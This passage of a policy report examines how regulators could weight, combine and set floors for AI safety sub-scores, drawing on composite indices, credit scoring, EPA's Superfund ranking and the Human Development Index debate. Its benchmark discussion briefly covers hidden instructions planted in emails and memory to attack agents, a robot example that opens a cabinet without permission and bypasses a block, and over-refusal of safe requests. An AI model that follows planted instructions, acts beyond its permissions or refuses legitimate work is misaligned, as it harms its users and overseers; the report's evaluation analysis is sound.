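A low effective weight is therefore less of a fault in a legal rule than in a ranking. Refusal decides none of the six verdicts because all six systems refuse dangerous requests at similar rates. If a new system scored 40 on refusal and 90 on honesty, its index would be 65 and it would fail because of its refusal score. The nominal weight still penalises a low refusal rate, even though no current system has one. A regulator should calculate effective weights to find out which sub-scores currently decide its verdicts,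 but it should not change the nominal weights just to match them.

### Counting one trait twice

Correlation between sub-scores can produce the same mismatch even when their spreads are equal. Paruolo and colleagues give the dean a second data set in which all three measures have the same variance, teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. A correlation of 1 means that two measures move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The squared correlation with the total is now 0.66 for both teaching and administration, but only 0.23 for publications. Someone who does well on teaching usually does well on administration too, so the two measures tend to raise or lower the total together.

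An AI index could give equal weights to refusing weapons questions, refusing hacking questions and protecting privacy. If the two refusal scores mostly reflect one general tendency to refuse, that tendency has a weight of two thirds. The OECD handbook describes the extreme case, in which two indicators measure exactly the same thing and what they measure gets the sum of their weights.

Highly correlated sub-scores can still measure different things, however. In the handbook's example of an electronic business index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the two could still represent different aspects of technology adoption. Similarly, refusals to help with weapons and hacking may correlate because developers train for both at once, but failures on them would harm different people in different ways. If the regulator would want to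 penalise a system for both failures, it should keep both sub-scores at full weight.

Negative correlations have the opposite effect. In the Sustainable Society Index, which compares countries, the pillars for sustainable use of resources and for a sustainable world each had a weight of 2/7. Paruolo and colleagues found that holding the first constant would remove roughly two thirds of the variance in the index, while holding the second constant would remove less than a tenth. AI developers face a similar conflict between refusing dangerous requests and answering legitimate ones. If the two scores had the same spread and were perfectly opposed, an equally weighted average would give the same index to a system that readily answers dangerous requests and one that refuses almost everything.

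Strong correlation between indicators can make their weights nearly irrelevant. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, but they were so strongly correlated that all four had about the same influence on the total. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". In a university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, by contrast, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but accounted for only about 9% of the combined main effects.

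Legislators cannot always choose nominal weights that give each indicator the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues looked for such weights for five indices built as weighted averages. In four of them, no set of positive weights would have given the indicators the relative importance that the original weights implied. A statute should therefore not promise that privacy will account for 20% of the verdict. It can promise a rate of exchange, such as one leak for one percentage point of refusals, because the formula fixes that rate regardless of which systems reach the market.

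### Equal weights, experts and statistics

Most composite indices use equal weights, which are easy to explain and do not openly favour any one behaviour. But the OECD handbook warns that equal weights can conceal a lack of evidence or agreement, and that they still express a judgement about each indicator's worth. The result also depends on whether the regulator first averages the tests within each behaviour, as the Systemic Risk Index does, or pools all the questions, as the Chinese standard does.

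Expert allocation makes the judgement explicit. In the handbook's version, each expert distributes a budget of points, often 100, among the indicators. The handbook recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists put too much strain on the experts. It also says methods involving experts, citizens and politicians work best where a national policy gives them a clear basis. A national regulator applying a statute is more likely to have such a basis than an organisation comparing countries.

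Pairwise comparison breaks the task into smaller questions. An expert might judge refusal twice as important as honesty, honesty twice as important as privacy, and refusal four times as important as privacy. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the expert instead called refusal three times as important as privacy, the answers would conflict. The analytic hierarchy process, the best-known version of the method, measures how inconsistent such answers are. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 for four behaviours to the 465 that the 31 risks in the Chinese standard would require.

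Regulators using either method usually ask experts how important each sub-score is, but the weights in a weighted average determine how much of a gain in one sub-score offsets a loss in another. An expert who thinks privacy is half as important as refusal has not said how many leaks would offset one dangerous answer. The regulator should ask that question directly, after it has fixed the scales. If it asks earlier, a later change to a scale's end point would alter the trade-off without anyone consulting the experts again.

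Statistical extraction derives weights from the pattern of scores. Principal components analysis, for example, finds the combination of sub-scores that varies most across systems, and gives the largest weights to sub-scores that rise and fall together. It needs no expert panel and can show that several tests measure the same trait. But it gives little weight to an indicator that varies independently of the others, however serious the harm it measures. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are hard to interpret and communicate, and that the developers of an index of product market regulation replaced them with a simpler method.

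AI systems also provide too few observations for this approach. The OECD handbook advises against such analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators. EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index covers 19 benchmarks but only 18 models. The release of a few new models could change the extracted weights, and so change whether products already on sale are legal.

Another statistical method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that suit it best. If a legislator applied it to AI without limits on the weights, the method could put all of System B's weight on refusal in the report's first example, giving it a score of 95 despite its 40 on privacy. The handbook also describes giving more weight to reliable data, which would reduce the influence of noisy tests but favour whatever is easiest to measure.

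### Credit scores and weights fitted to an outcome

A regulator doesn't need to ask anyone for weights if it has an outcome to predict. Credit scoring is a familiar example. eCFR's *§ 1254.2 Definitions*, part of the US rules on housing finance, describes a credit score as a value or category derived from a statistical tool that lenders use for prediction. The main outcome of interest is default, when the borrower fails to repay.

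To build a score, an analyst collects past loans and records what the lender could have known about each borrower at the time. The analyst also records who later defaulted. A typical model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where *p* is the probability of default, each *x* is a fact about the borrower, such as the number of missed payments, and each *b* is a weight. A computer finds the weights that best fit the recorded defaults, and the analyst checks the predictions on loans that played no part in the fitting. The model takes correlation into account. If two facts carry the same information, the second adds little to the prediction, so the pair does not count twice.

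FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, publishes the approximate importance of five categories:

| Category | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% |
| Amounts owed | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 15% |
| New credit | 10% |
| Types of credit used | 10% |

The shares describe borrowers in general, and the categories can matter differently for a particular person, such as someone who has only recently started borrowing. The shares are a summary for the public, and nobody could calculate a score from them.

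Fitting the weights removes the need to argue about each one, but it still requires value judgements. Someone has to choose default as the outcome and decide which facts the model may use. The lender then chooses a cutoff, such as 620 in mortgage lending, based on how much risk it will accept.

American law has a standard for deciding when this work is good enough. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs discrimination in lending. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness mechanically from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a system must meet four conditions:

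- Its data must come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- Its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing losses from bad debt.
- Its developers must have built and validated it using accepted statistical principles.
- Its users must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary to keep it predictive.

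BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that the standard matters only if a scoring system considers an applicant's age. A lender may lawfully use a system that does not meet the standard, but the regulation then treats the system as judgmental and limits its use of age more strictly. Even a system that meets the standard may not count being 62 or older against an applicant.

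An AI law could require any index that decides whether a product is legal to meet the four conditions. The requirement to revalidate would be especially useful, because weights fitted to last year's models may not predict harm from this year's. The first condition would be the hardest to meet, since it requires known examples of both good and bad outcomes.

### What behaviour scores could predict

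A regulator could use several common harms as outcomes, fitting privacy scores to confirmed leaks per million conversations, honesty scores to the cost of mistakes in customer service, and security scores to successful attacks on deployed agents. Part of the data could come from the incident reports that some state laws now require.

Such data would be much weaker than a lender's. A lender can observe millions of separate loans, while a regulator might have a few dozen important AI models. Harm also depends on who uses a model and for what, so a fairly safe model with many careless users could have a worse record than a dangerous one with few users. Companies that look harder for incidents will also find more of them. The regulator would have to adjust for these differences. Developers may also replace a model before enough incidents have accumulated.

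Serious harm may be too rare to use for fitting weights. Suppose each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. A regulator that observes 20 systems for a year has a 98% chance of seeing none. If it sees none, every system has the same recorded outcome, so the regulator cannot use the data to choose between sets of weights. An old statistical rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per fitted weight. By that rule, an index of four behaviours would need at least 40 catastrophes, or about 40,000 system-years of observation at the assumed rate.

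One response is to fit the weights to more frequent events that may precede a catastrophe. For example, testers could record how often a model gives correct and useful help with a simulated weapons project. This provides data before anyone is harmed. But it assumes that success in the simulation predicts success outside it, which is hard to check because real attacks are rare.

The regulator could also estimate expected harm directly. Suppose a drop of one percentage point in refusal leads to 1,000 more answers to dangerous requests each year, and each answer has a 1 in a million chance of leading to a loss of $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million. If a drop of one point in privacy leads to 5,000 more leaks costing $40 each, the loss is $200,000, so refusal should have five times the weight of privacy. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss from the drop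 in refusal is only $100,000, and privacy should have twice the weight of refusal. The regulator could hardly tell from the evidence which probability is right. The calculation is still useful because it shows critics which assumption to dispute. A legislature that finds the assumption too uncertain can take catastrophic risks out of the average and give them a separate floor.

### How AI benchmarks of 2026 set their weights

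Recent AI benchmarks mostly rely on their developers' judgement. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether robots stay within their authority, recover safely from failures and accept human intervention. The test combines 18 metrics into four groups and the groups into one score, using 22 weights, one for each metric and each group. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated any of these weights against evidence, and they use equal weights by default as a neutral choice.

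The default produces unequal weights for individual metrics, because the groups differ in size:

| Group | Metrics | Weight of the group | Weight of each metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised use of capabilities | 3 | 25% | 8.3% |
| Recovery from failure | 4 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Safety after upgrades | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Accountability | 6 | 25% | 4.2% |

Each metric of authorised use therefore counts twice as much as each metric of accountability, such as how quickly a person can intervene. Equal weights for all 18 metrics would instead give accountability a third of the total weight and authorised use a sixth.

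A worked example in the paper also shows how one action can count twice. A kitchen robot looking for a mug opens a cabinet without the permission it needs. This is one of its four actions, so its rate of unauthorised actions is 25%. Opening the cabinet also counts as bypassing a block. The group score of 0.58 is the average of 0.75 for the unauthorised-action rate, 0 for the bypass count and 1 for a third metric that the action did not affect. After normalisation, the bypass count therefore lowers the group score four times as much as the rate does. Qin and colleagues recommend publishing the separate scores and checking whether rankings change under three sets of weights.

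Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, address a different problem, which is that some sub-scores make no sense for some tasks. Their benchmark tests the security of AI agents that handle email, payments and other work. It scores whether an agent prevents harm, whether it recognises the attack, and whether it completes the user's legitimate task. If a user simply asks for something malicious, there is no legitimate task to complete. Scoring the agent at 0 or 100 for that part would be arbitrary, so the benchmark sets the weight to zero and changes the others:

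| Type of task | Preventing harm | Recognising the attack | Completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, corrupted memory or malicious add-ons | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Malicious request from the user | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Agent's own mistake, with no attacker | 1.0 | – | – |

Dropping a sub-score requires a new decision about the remaining weights. For malicious requests, keeping the original ratio of 0.6 to 0.2 would give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but Li and colleagues use 0.7 and 0.3. An agent scoring 90 on preventing harm and 40 on recognising the attack gets 75 under their weights and 77.5 under the original ratio, which could change a legal verdict. The mix of tasks also affects how much each sub-score counts overall. The overall score gives equal weight to five types of risk. Preventing harm has a weight of 0.6 in the three types in the table's first row, but 0.70 overall.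 A law using this method would have to fix the mix of tasks as well as the weights.

When attackers in the benchmark hid instructions in material such as emails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 on preventing harm but below 25 on recognising the attack. If recognition has a weight of 0.2, the low score takes at least 15 points off the composite score. A legislator concerned only with actual harm might set that weight to zero. Li and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids harm without noticing the attack may be vulnerable to a more persistent attacker, which would justify keeping the weight above zero.

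Refusal presents the most difficult choice of weights, because a model can err in two directions. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that combining over-refusal and under-refusal into one number sets a price on each error and assumes a proportion of unsafe requests. If *q* is the share of dangerous requests in a test, *u* the share of those that the model answers and *o* the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

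error rate = qu + (1 − q)o

Suppose a permissive model answers 20% of dangerous requests and refuses 2% of safe ones, while a cautious model answers 2% of dangerous requests and refuses 20% of safe ones. If 90% of the test requests are dangerous, the permissive model has an error rate of 18.2% and the cautious one 3.8%. If only 10% are dangerous, the rates swap. The proportion of dangerous requests in the test therefore determines which model appears better.

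A test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous requests avoids favouring either model in this example, but it still implies a judgement about how bad each error is. If only one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, giving *u* and *o* equal weight treats one dangerous answer as being as bad as 999 wrongful refusals. That ratio might be far too low for help with a biological weapon and far too high for a mildly rude joke. Reynolds recommends reporting the two rates separately, which the Chinese standard does by giving each its own test and limit. A regulator that wanted to combine them would have to state how bad it considers each error and what share of requests it expects to be dangerous, and offer evidence for both.

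## Deciding how far one strength may offset another weakness

How far a strength can offset a weakness depends on the formula as well as the weights. In a weighted average, an extra point on privacy adds the same amount to the total whether the system's privacy score is 40 or 90. Other formulas make a point count for more when the score is low, so the choice of formula can change whether a system passes even if every sub-score and weight stays the same.

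### Four formulas applied to two systems

In the report's first example, System A scored 76 on every behaviour. System B scored 95 on refusing dangerous requests, 90 on honesty, 40 on privacy and 30 on equal treatment. The weights were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the cutoff was 75.

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

index = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

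A third formula starts from the shortfalls, *d* = 100 − *s*. It squares them, takes their weighted average and subtracts the square root from 100:

index = 100 − √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + … + wₙdₙ²)

This formula subtracts the weighted root-mean-square of the shortfalls from 100, so a higher index is better. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. System B's shortfalls are 5, 10, 60 and 70, and their weighted squares add up to 10 + 30 + 720 + 490 = 1,250. The square root is 35.4, so the index is 100 − 35.4 = 64.6. The fourth formula takes the lowest score.

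| Formula | System A | System B | B's verdict at a cutoff of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 76 | 76 | Pass |
| Weighted geometric mean | 76 | 70.1 | Fail |
| Root-mean-square of shortfalls | 76 | 64.6 | Fail |
| Minimum | 76 | 30 | Fail |

System A gets 76 under every formula because its scores are all equal, and the formulas differ only in how they treat uneven scores. Requiring the minimum score to reach 75 is the same as a conjunctive rule with a pass mark of 75, so it allows no compensation.

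The geometric mean still allows some offsetting. With perfect scores on refusal and honesty, System B would reach 73.8, so it could not pass without improving on privacy or equal treatment. Raising privacy from 40 to about 57 would be enough. A score of zero on any behaviour makes the whole index zero, but a system can still pass with a very low score on a behaviour that has a small weight. For example, a system with perfect scores on everything else would pass with an equal-treatment score of 6.

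Whether a system passes also depends on the cutoff. If the regulator switched to the geometric mean and lowered the cutoff to 70, System B would pass by less than a tenth of a point.

### The rate of exchange between two behaviours

The rate of exchange is the number of points on one behaviour that offset one point on another. Suppose the score on behaviour *i* rises by a small amount *a*, and the score on behaviour *j* falls by just enough, *b*, to keep the index the same. In a weighted average, the gain is wᵢa and the loss is wⱼb. Setting them equal gives

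b/a = wᵢ/wⱼ

The weights of privacy and refusal are 0.2 and 0.4, so one privacy point is always worth 0.5 refusal points.

For the geometric mean, it is easier to work with the logarithm of the index, which is the weighted average of the logarithms of the scores. A small rise of *a* in sᵢ adds wᵢa/sᵢ to that logarithm, so gains count in proportion to the existing score. Setting wᵢa/sᵢ equal to wⱼb/sⱼ gives

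b/a = (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (sⱼ/sᵢ)

For System B, this rate is 0.5 × 95/40, or about 1.2. A privacy point is now worth more than a refusal point, although privacy has half the weight. If System B's privacy score rose to 95, the rate would return to 0.5.

With the root-mean-square of shortfalls, the rate is (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (dᵢ/dⱼ), which is 0.5 × 60/5 = 6 for System B. This rate holds only for very small changes, because a drop in the refusal score quickly enlarges its small shortfall, so a gain of one whole privacy point would offset a drop of about 4 refusal points. When the index is the minimum score, neither privacy nor refusal has any effect, because System B's lowest score is equal treatment.

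Regulators can use these rates to check a formula before adopting it. If they would not let a developer give up four points of refusal for one point of privacy, they should not use the third formula with these weights and scales.

### The Superfund Hazard Ranking System

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has combined scores in a similar way since 1982. Its Hazard Ranking System screens polluted sites for the National Priorities List, and listed sites are eligible for long-term cleanup paid for by the federal Superfund programme. In this system, a higher score means greater danger.

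Inspectors score four pathways by which pollution can reach people or nature: ground water, surface water, soil and air. As EPA's *Section 3*, part of an online training course, explains, each pathway score is the product of three numbers divided by 82,500:

- The likelihood of a release has a maximum of 550.
- The waste's characteristics, such as its toxicity and quantity, have a maximum of 100.
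- The targets, such as the people and sensitive environments nearby, have a maximum of 150.

If all three are at their maximum, the pathway scores 100. Because the numbers are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the score, and a pathway with no targets scores zero however toxic the waste is. The site score is then

site score = √((S₁² + S₂² + S₃² + S₄²)/4)

A site qualifies for the list at a score of 28.50. One pathway at 57 is enough even if the other three are at zero, because the square root of 57²/4 is 28.5. Two pathways with equal scores would each need about 40.3 if the other two were at zero, and four would each need 28.5. With a plain average, a site with one pathway at 100 and three at zero would score only 25 and would not qualify.

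EPA's *Addition of a Subsurface Intrusion Component to the Hazard Ranking System* (2017) defends this feature by pointing out that some extremely dangerous sites threaten people in only one way. For example, leaking drums may poison drinking-water wells but be buried too deep to pollute the air or surface water. A geometric mean, which is strict when high scores are good, can be very lenient when high scores are bad. It would be even worse than a plain average for such a site, because the zeros for air and surface water would make the total zero.

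The formula also rewards further increases in a pathway score that is already high more than similar increases in a low one. Raising a site's only pathway score from 50 to 60 adds 5 points to the site score, while adding a second pathway at 10 to a site with one at 50 adds about half a point. The training page gives these gains as 10 points and 1 point because it leaves out the division by four under the square root. To reach the qualifying score of 28.50, a site with one pathway at 50 needs 7 more points on that pathway or about 27 on another. Inspectors can start with the pathway likely to score highest and stop if it scores below 28.50, since the site score can never exceed the highest pathway score.

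A site's score reflects only the dangers that the formula measures. Until 2017, the formula did not cover toxic vapours that seep from the ground into buildings. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, warned in 2010 that seriously contaminated sites might go without cleanup as a result. EPA responded by adding these vapours to the soil pathway.

### How EPA chose 28.50

EPA set the cutoff at 28.50 because the Superfund law of 1980 required it to list at least 400 sites if practicable, and that score produced a first list of 406. EPA's *Amendment to National Oil and Hazardous Substance Contingency Plan; National Priorities List* (1984) states that the agency had not determined that sites below the cutoff were free of significant risk.

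One commenter objected that the cutoff should depend on risk instead of a target number of sites. EPA replied that it had no scientific evidence for a different cutoff. It had considered raising the cutoff to keep the list at about 400 sites, but kept 28.50 to treat new sites the same way as earlier ones. The list grew to 538 sites in that year's update.

EPA also explained that the scores measure relative risk, because a full risk assessment of every site would take far more time and money. It presented the list in groups of 50, since small differences in score did not necessarily reflect different levels of risk. By September 2016, it had assessed 52,859 sites and listed 1,782 of them, or about 3%.

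The Hazard Ranking System is a better precedent for the formula than for the cutoff. Listing a site leads to a closer investigation, which can show that the site needs no cleanup. Listing does not make the owner liable, although owners have challenged listings in court. An AI regulator could likewise use a rough cutoff to choose which systems to examine more closely. A cutoff set by quota would be much harder to defend if systems that fell short were banned, because regulators would be keeping products off the market without having found them too dangerous.

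The Superfund formula gives System A a score of 24 and System B a score of 46.4 when applied to the two AI systems' shortfalls. With EPA's cutoff, only System B would go on the list for closer examination.

### The Human Development Index and its geometric mean

The best-known dispute about compensation concerns the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each normalised to a scale from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was the plain average of the three scores. UNDP then replaced the average with the geometric mean:

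index = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

In *Measuring Wellbeing* (2011), Klugman and Kovacevic defended the change on behalf of the office that produces the index. Under the old formula, the priority given to health did not depend on how healthy a country already was. They argued that people can make up for some weaknesses with other strengths, but need a basic level in each area. For example, education is of little use to someone who is starving.

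They describe the new formula as a compromise, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution, which expresses how easily one dimension can replace another. It is infinite for a plain average, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. If σ is the elasticity, the rate of exchange for this family of formulas is

b/a = (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (sⱼ/sᵢ)^(1/σ)

A regulator can choose a value between these. With an elasticity of 2, System B would score 73.2, and one of its privacy points would be worth about 0.8 refusal points.

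Klugman and Kovacevic chose an elasticity of 1 partly because rankings then do not depend on the units. Multiplying every country's health score by the same number leaves the order unchanged, whereas in a plain average it would change the weight of health. However, the choice of zero point can still change the rankings. Suppose System B had 30 leaks, which gives it a privacy score of 40 on a scale where 50 leaks score zero. If the regulator moved the zero point to 30 leaks, System B's weighted average would fall from 76 to 68, but its geometric mean would fall from 70.1 to 0.

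### Ravallion's objection and the reply

Martin Ravallion, then head of development research at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs that the new formula produced. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra annual income per person would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy. The amount was about $9,000 in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average annual income by 52 cents and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have counted as progress in human development.

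The geometric mean produces this result because it rewards proportional gains. Zimbabwe's recorded income was $176 per person, barely above the $163 that scored zero, so its income score was only about 0.01, and one more dollar would have raised that score by about 7%. UNDP had wanted to prevent high scores from hiding low ones, but where income was the lowest score, the formula made an extra year of life worth almost nothing relative to income. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

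Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office, replied that any formula that gives priority to a country's weakest dimension produces low values of this kind. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, he also rejected interpreting the rates as the value of a life-year. In his view, the index measures people's capabilities, their opportunities to pursue a life they value. Extra income expands those opportunities greatly in a very poor country and hardly at all in a rich one, so the rate of exchange should differ between them. He added that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should give health more priority than before, which a plain average cannot reflect.

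Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP could not dismiss the rates as irrelevant while defending a change meant to alter them. He also argued that UNDP could have limited compensation in a less objectionable way by using Satya Chakravarty's index, which raises each score to a power between 0 and 1, such as 1/2, and averages the results. An improvement still counts more when the score is low, but a zero in one dimension does not cancel the scores in the others. Rodríguez complained that Ravallion's version also dropped the special treatment of income, which enters the UNDP index as a logarithm, without giving an ethical reason.

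*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible rates of exchange, but the UNDP index produces more sensible rankings.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, goes further than Ravallion and recommends returning to the plain average. He argues that an extra year of life should count equally in every country. He also disputes UNDP's claim that the geometric mean ensures changes are noticed. Suppose a country scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on education and zero on income. Raising health to 0.8 increases its plain average from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves its geometric mean at zero. Anand cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe, with its schooling and income unchanged, would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country.

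Anand also objects that the geometric mean cannot be split into separate amounts that add up to the index, as a plain average can. This matters for a legal rule because a developer that failed could not see exactly how many points each weakness took off the total. A regulator could still tell the developer how far each score would have to rise for the system to pass.

Rodríguez's reply is more convincing for a published index than for a pass-fail line. Hardly any government would shorten its citizens' lives to move up a UN ranking, but a developer whose product is one point below the cutoff has a strong reason to use any trade-off the formula allows. A regulator should therefore calculate the trade-off rates for very uneven systems as well as typical ones, because the rates can become extreme when one score is close to zero.

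### A geometric mean in an AI index

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) rates how autonomous an AI system is by taking a weighted geometric mean of ten dimensions, including planning, memory, use of tools and control of physical machines. Chojecki wants to penalise lopsided systems, so that one outstanding ability cannot produce a high rating. Systems must also reach thresholds on particular dimensions to move up a level. The paper illustrates the scale with synthetic data.

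The leaking drums example applies here because this index measures capability rather than safety. Suppose the ten dimensions have equal weights, and a software agent scores 0.9 on nine of them but 0.01 on controlling physical machines. Its geometric mean is 0.57, compared with a plain average of 0.81. The lower figure may be a fair measure of general autonomy. But a regulator who used it to look for dangerous systems would underestimate an agent that could do great damage through software alone.

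### The case for and against compensation in AI law

The economic argument for compensation is that it lets developers improve where improvement costs least. Suppose a system is five points short of the cutoff on a weighted average. It could close the gap with 25 more points on privacy, at $4 million each, or 12.5 more on refusal, at $1 million each. The privacy route would cost $100 million and the refusal route $12.5 million, so a rule that required the developer to improve privacy would make it pay eight times as much for the same gain in the index. The public gets equal value from the cheaper route only if the weights reflect the harm that each point prevents, and if a point prevents as much harm at a score of 40 as at 90.

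Compensation also reduces the effect of random error in any single test. Suppose each of System A's true scores is 76, but each test has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. These errors partly cancel in the weighted average, so its standard deviation is only 2.2 points. System A would then clear a cutoff of 75 about 68% of the time. If the rule used the lowest score instead, System A would have to score 75 or higher on all four tests, which would happen about 13% of the time. A rule without compensation therefore needs more accurate tests or lower pass marks.

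The main argument against letting strengths offset weaknesses is that a system can pass despite a serious failure, such as System B's poor protection of privacy. The people whose phone numbers System B leaks may never have used it, and they gain little from its honest answers to others. Economists would say that the benefits are large enough to compensate these people, but the formula doesn't require anyone to do so.

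An average also understates the danger when an attacker can search for the weak point, as with the reworded requests in the Systemic Risk Index. The lowest score is then a better measure, as long as the tests are accurate enough to identify the real weak point.

### Which behaviours can be traded

UNDP allows more offsetting in some parts of its index than in others. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use a geometric mean to combine health, education and income, but a plain average within education, so the years of schooling that children can expect may fully offset the years that adults have had. UNDP considers this reasonable because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are keen to get all children into school. Benin scores 0.578 for children and 0.213 for adults, which gives it an education score of 0.396. A geometric mean would have given it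 0.351.

An AI index could have the same two layers, with an average within each group of similar behaviours and a stricter formula for combining the groups. The regulator would then have to decide which behaviours belong together. Letting a strength in one behaviour offset a weakness in another is easier to defend if failures in both cause similar harm, affect the same people and can be put right afterwards.

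| Pair of behaviours | Can one offset the other? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not leaking phone numbers and not leaking email addresses | Yes | The harms are similar and affect the same kind of people |
| Accuracy about history and accuracy about geography | Yes, in a general assistant | Most errors are minor, and users can correct them |
| Refusing weapons questions and lacking useful weapons knowledge | Yes, by multiplication | Serious help requires both an answer and useful content |
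| Refusing dangerous requests and answering safe ones | Only for mild dangers | Extra convenience can outweigh a rude joke but not help with a weapon |
| Honesty and privacy | Rarely | Users benefit from honesty, while leaks may harm other people |
| Refusing weapons questions and equal treatment | No | Preventing a disaster does not repair discrimination against a particular person |

A model's refusals of weapons questions and its weapons knowledge combine like the factors within a Superfund pathway, where harm requires a release, toxic waste and people nearby. If a model answers 10% of weapons questions and 20% of those answers are useful, it gives useful help on 2% of the questions. A model that answers 40% but gives useful content in only 5% of its answers also gives useful help on 2%. The second model's ignorance fully offsets its weaker refusals, so a regulator could multiply the two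 rates and score the result as one behaviour.

Testers would have to measure both rates on the same questions. If they measured usefulness on questions that the model normally refuses, multiplying the rates could give the wrong result, because a model may refuse the questions it could answer best. The offset would also become invalid if the developer later gave the model better knowledge of weapons without improving its refusals.

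A stricter formula makes a weakness harder to offset, but it still allows the offset, even between criteria that should not be traded off. The geometric mean would still pass a system that scored 6 on equal treatment and perfectly on everything else, so a legislature that regards equal treatment as a right would need to set a minimum score for it.

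## Setting minimum scores on single dimensions

If the floor is 50 on every behaviour, System A passes and System B fails, because System B scored 40 on privacy and 30 on equal treatment. A fixed minimum is the simplest kind of floor, but agencies and researchers use several others, and System B passes under some of them.

### Six kinds of floor

An absolute minimum is a fixed score that every system must reach. A relative minimum depends on how other systems scored, and might, for example, fail the lowest quarter. A cap limits the grade a system can receive if one sub-score is poor, while a deduction takes away points or grades. A veto fails a system for a specific fault, such as the major privacy breach in the Cross-Compliance Index. A regulator can also multiply the index by a safety score, so that a low safety score reduces the total.

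Here is how each kind might treat the two systems, with the cutoff at 75:

| Kind | Example of a rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute minimum | Every score must be at least 50 | Pass | Fail |
| Relative minimum | No score may be in the lowest quarter of systems tested | Depends on competitors | Depends on competitors |
| Cap | A system with any score below 50 gets at most a restricted licence | Full licence | Restricted licence |
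| Deduction | Each score below 50 takes 10 points off the index | 76, pass | 56, fail |
| Veto | A confirmed leak of medical records fails the system | Pass, unless it leaks them | Pass, unless it leaks them |
| Multiplier | The privacy score, as a fraction, multiplies the weighted average of the other three | 57.8, fail | 34, fail |

The multiplier lowers every total, so a regulator would have to lower the cutoff too. With a cutoff of 55, System A would pass and System B would fail.

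With a deduction, high scores on other dimensions can still make up for a low one. A system with 49 on equal treatment and perfect scores elsewhere has an index of 94.9, so it would pass even after losing 10 points. Under an absolute minimum of 50, it would fail because it is one point short.

A single failure can trigger a veto, however low the failure rate, which can be unfair to popular products. If two systems each leak a medical record once in ten million conversations, the one with a billion conversations will almost certainly trigger the veto, while the one with a thousand almost certainly won't. A veto works best for faults that an acceptable system should never commit, or for faults that appear in a test of fixed length.

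Relative minimums can fail many systems, even when all of them perform well. If 20 systems are tested and the lowest quarter on each behaviour fails, five will fail on privacy even if all 20 protect it well. With four behaviours, between five and 20 systems will fail, depending on how much the lowest quarters overlap. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, applies a relative minimum to hospitals. JD Supra's *CMS Issues IPPS and LTCH PPS Final Rule for FY 2024* describes a 1% payment cut for the quarter of hospitals that perform worst on conditions patients acquire there, such as infections. The penalty will continue in fiscal year 2027, according to the Virginia Department of Health. Always penalising the lowest quarter may be tolerable when the penalty is 1% of payments, but it would be hard to justify when the penalty is a ban on the product.

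A statute should also state an absolute minimum in the original units, because a change to the scale can let a system pass without improving. On a privacy scale that runs from 100 for no leaks to zero for 50 leaks per thousand conversations, a minimum score of 50 permits up to 25 leaks. System B, with 30 leaks, scores 40 and fails. If the regulator later moved the zero point to 100 leaks, System B would score 70 and pass with the same 30 leaks.

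### How the US hospital star rating works

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, rates hospitals from one to five stars to help patients choose. A one-star rating doesn't close a hospital, so the system is not a legal pass-fail line. But CMS has had to decide in public how to rate hospitals whose high total scores hide poor safety.

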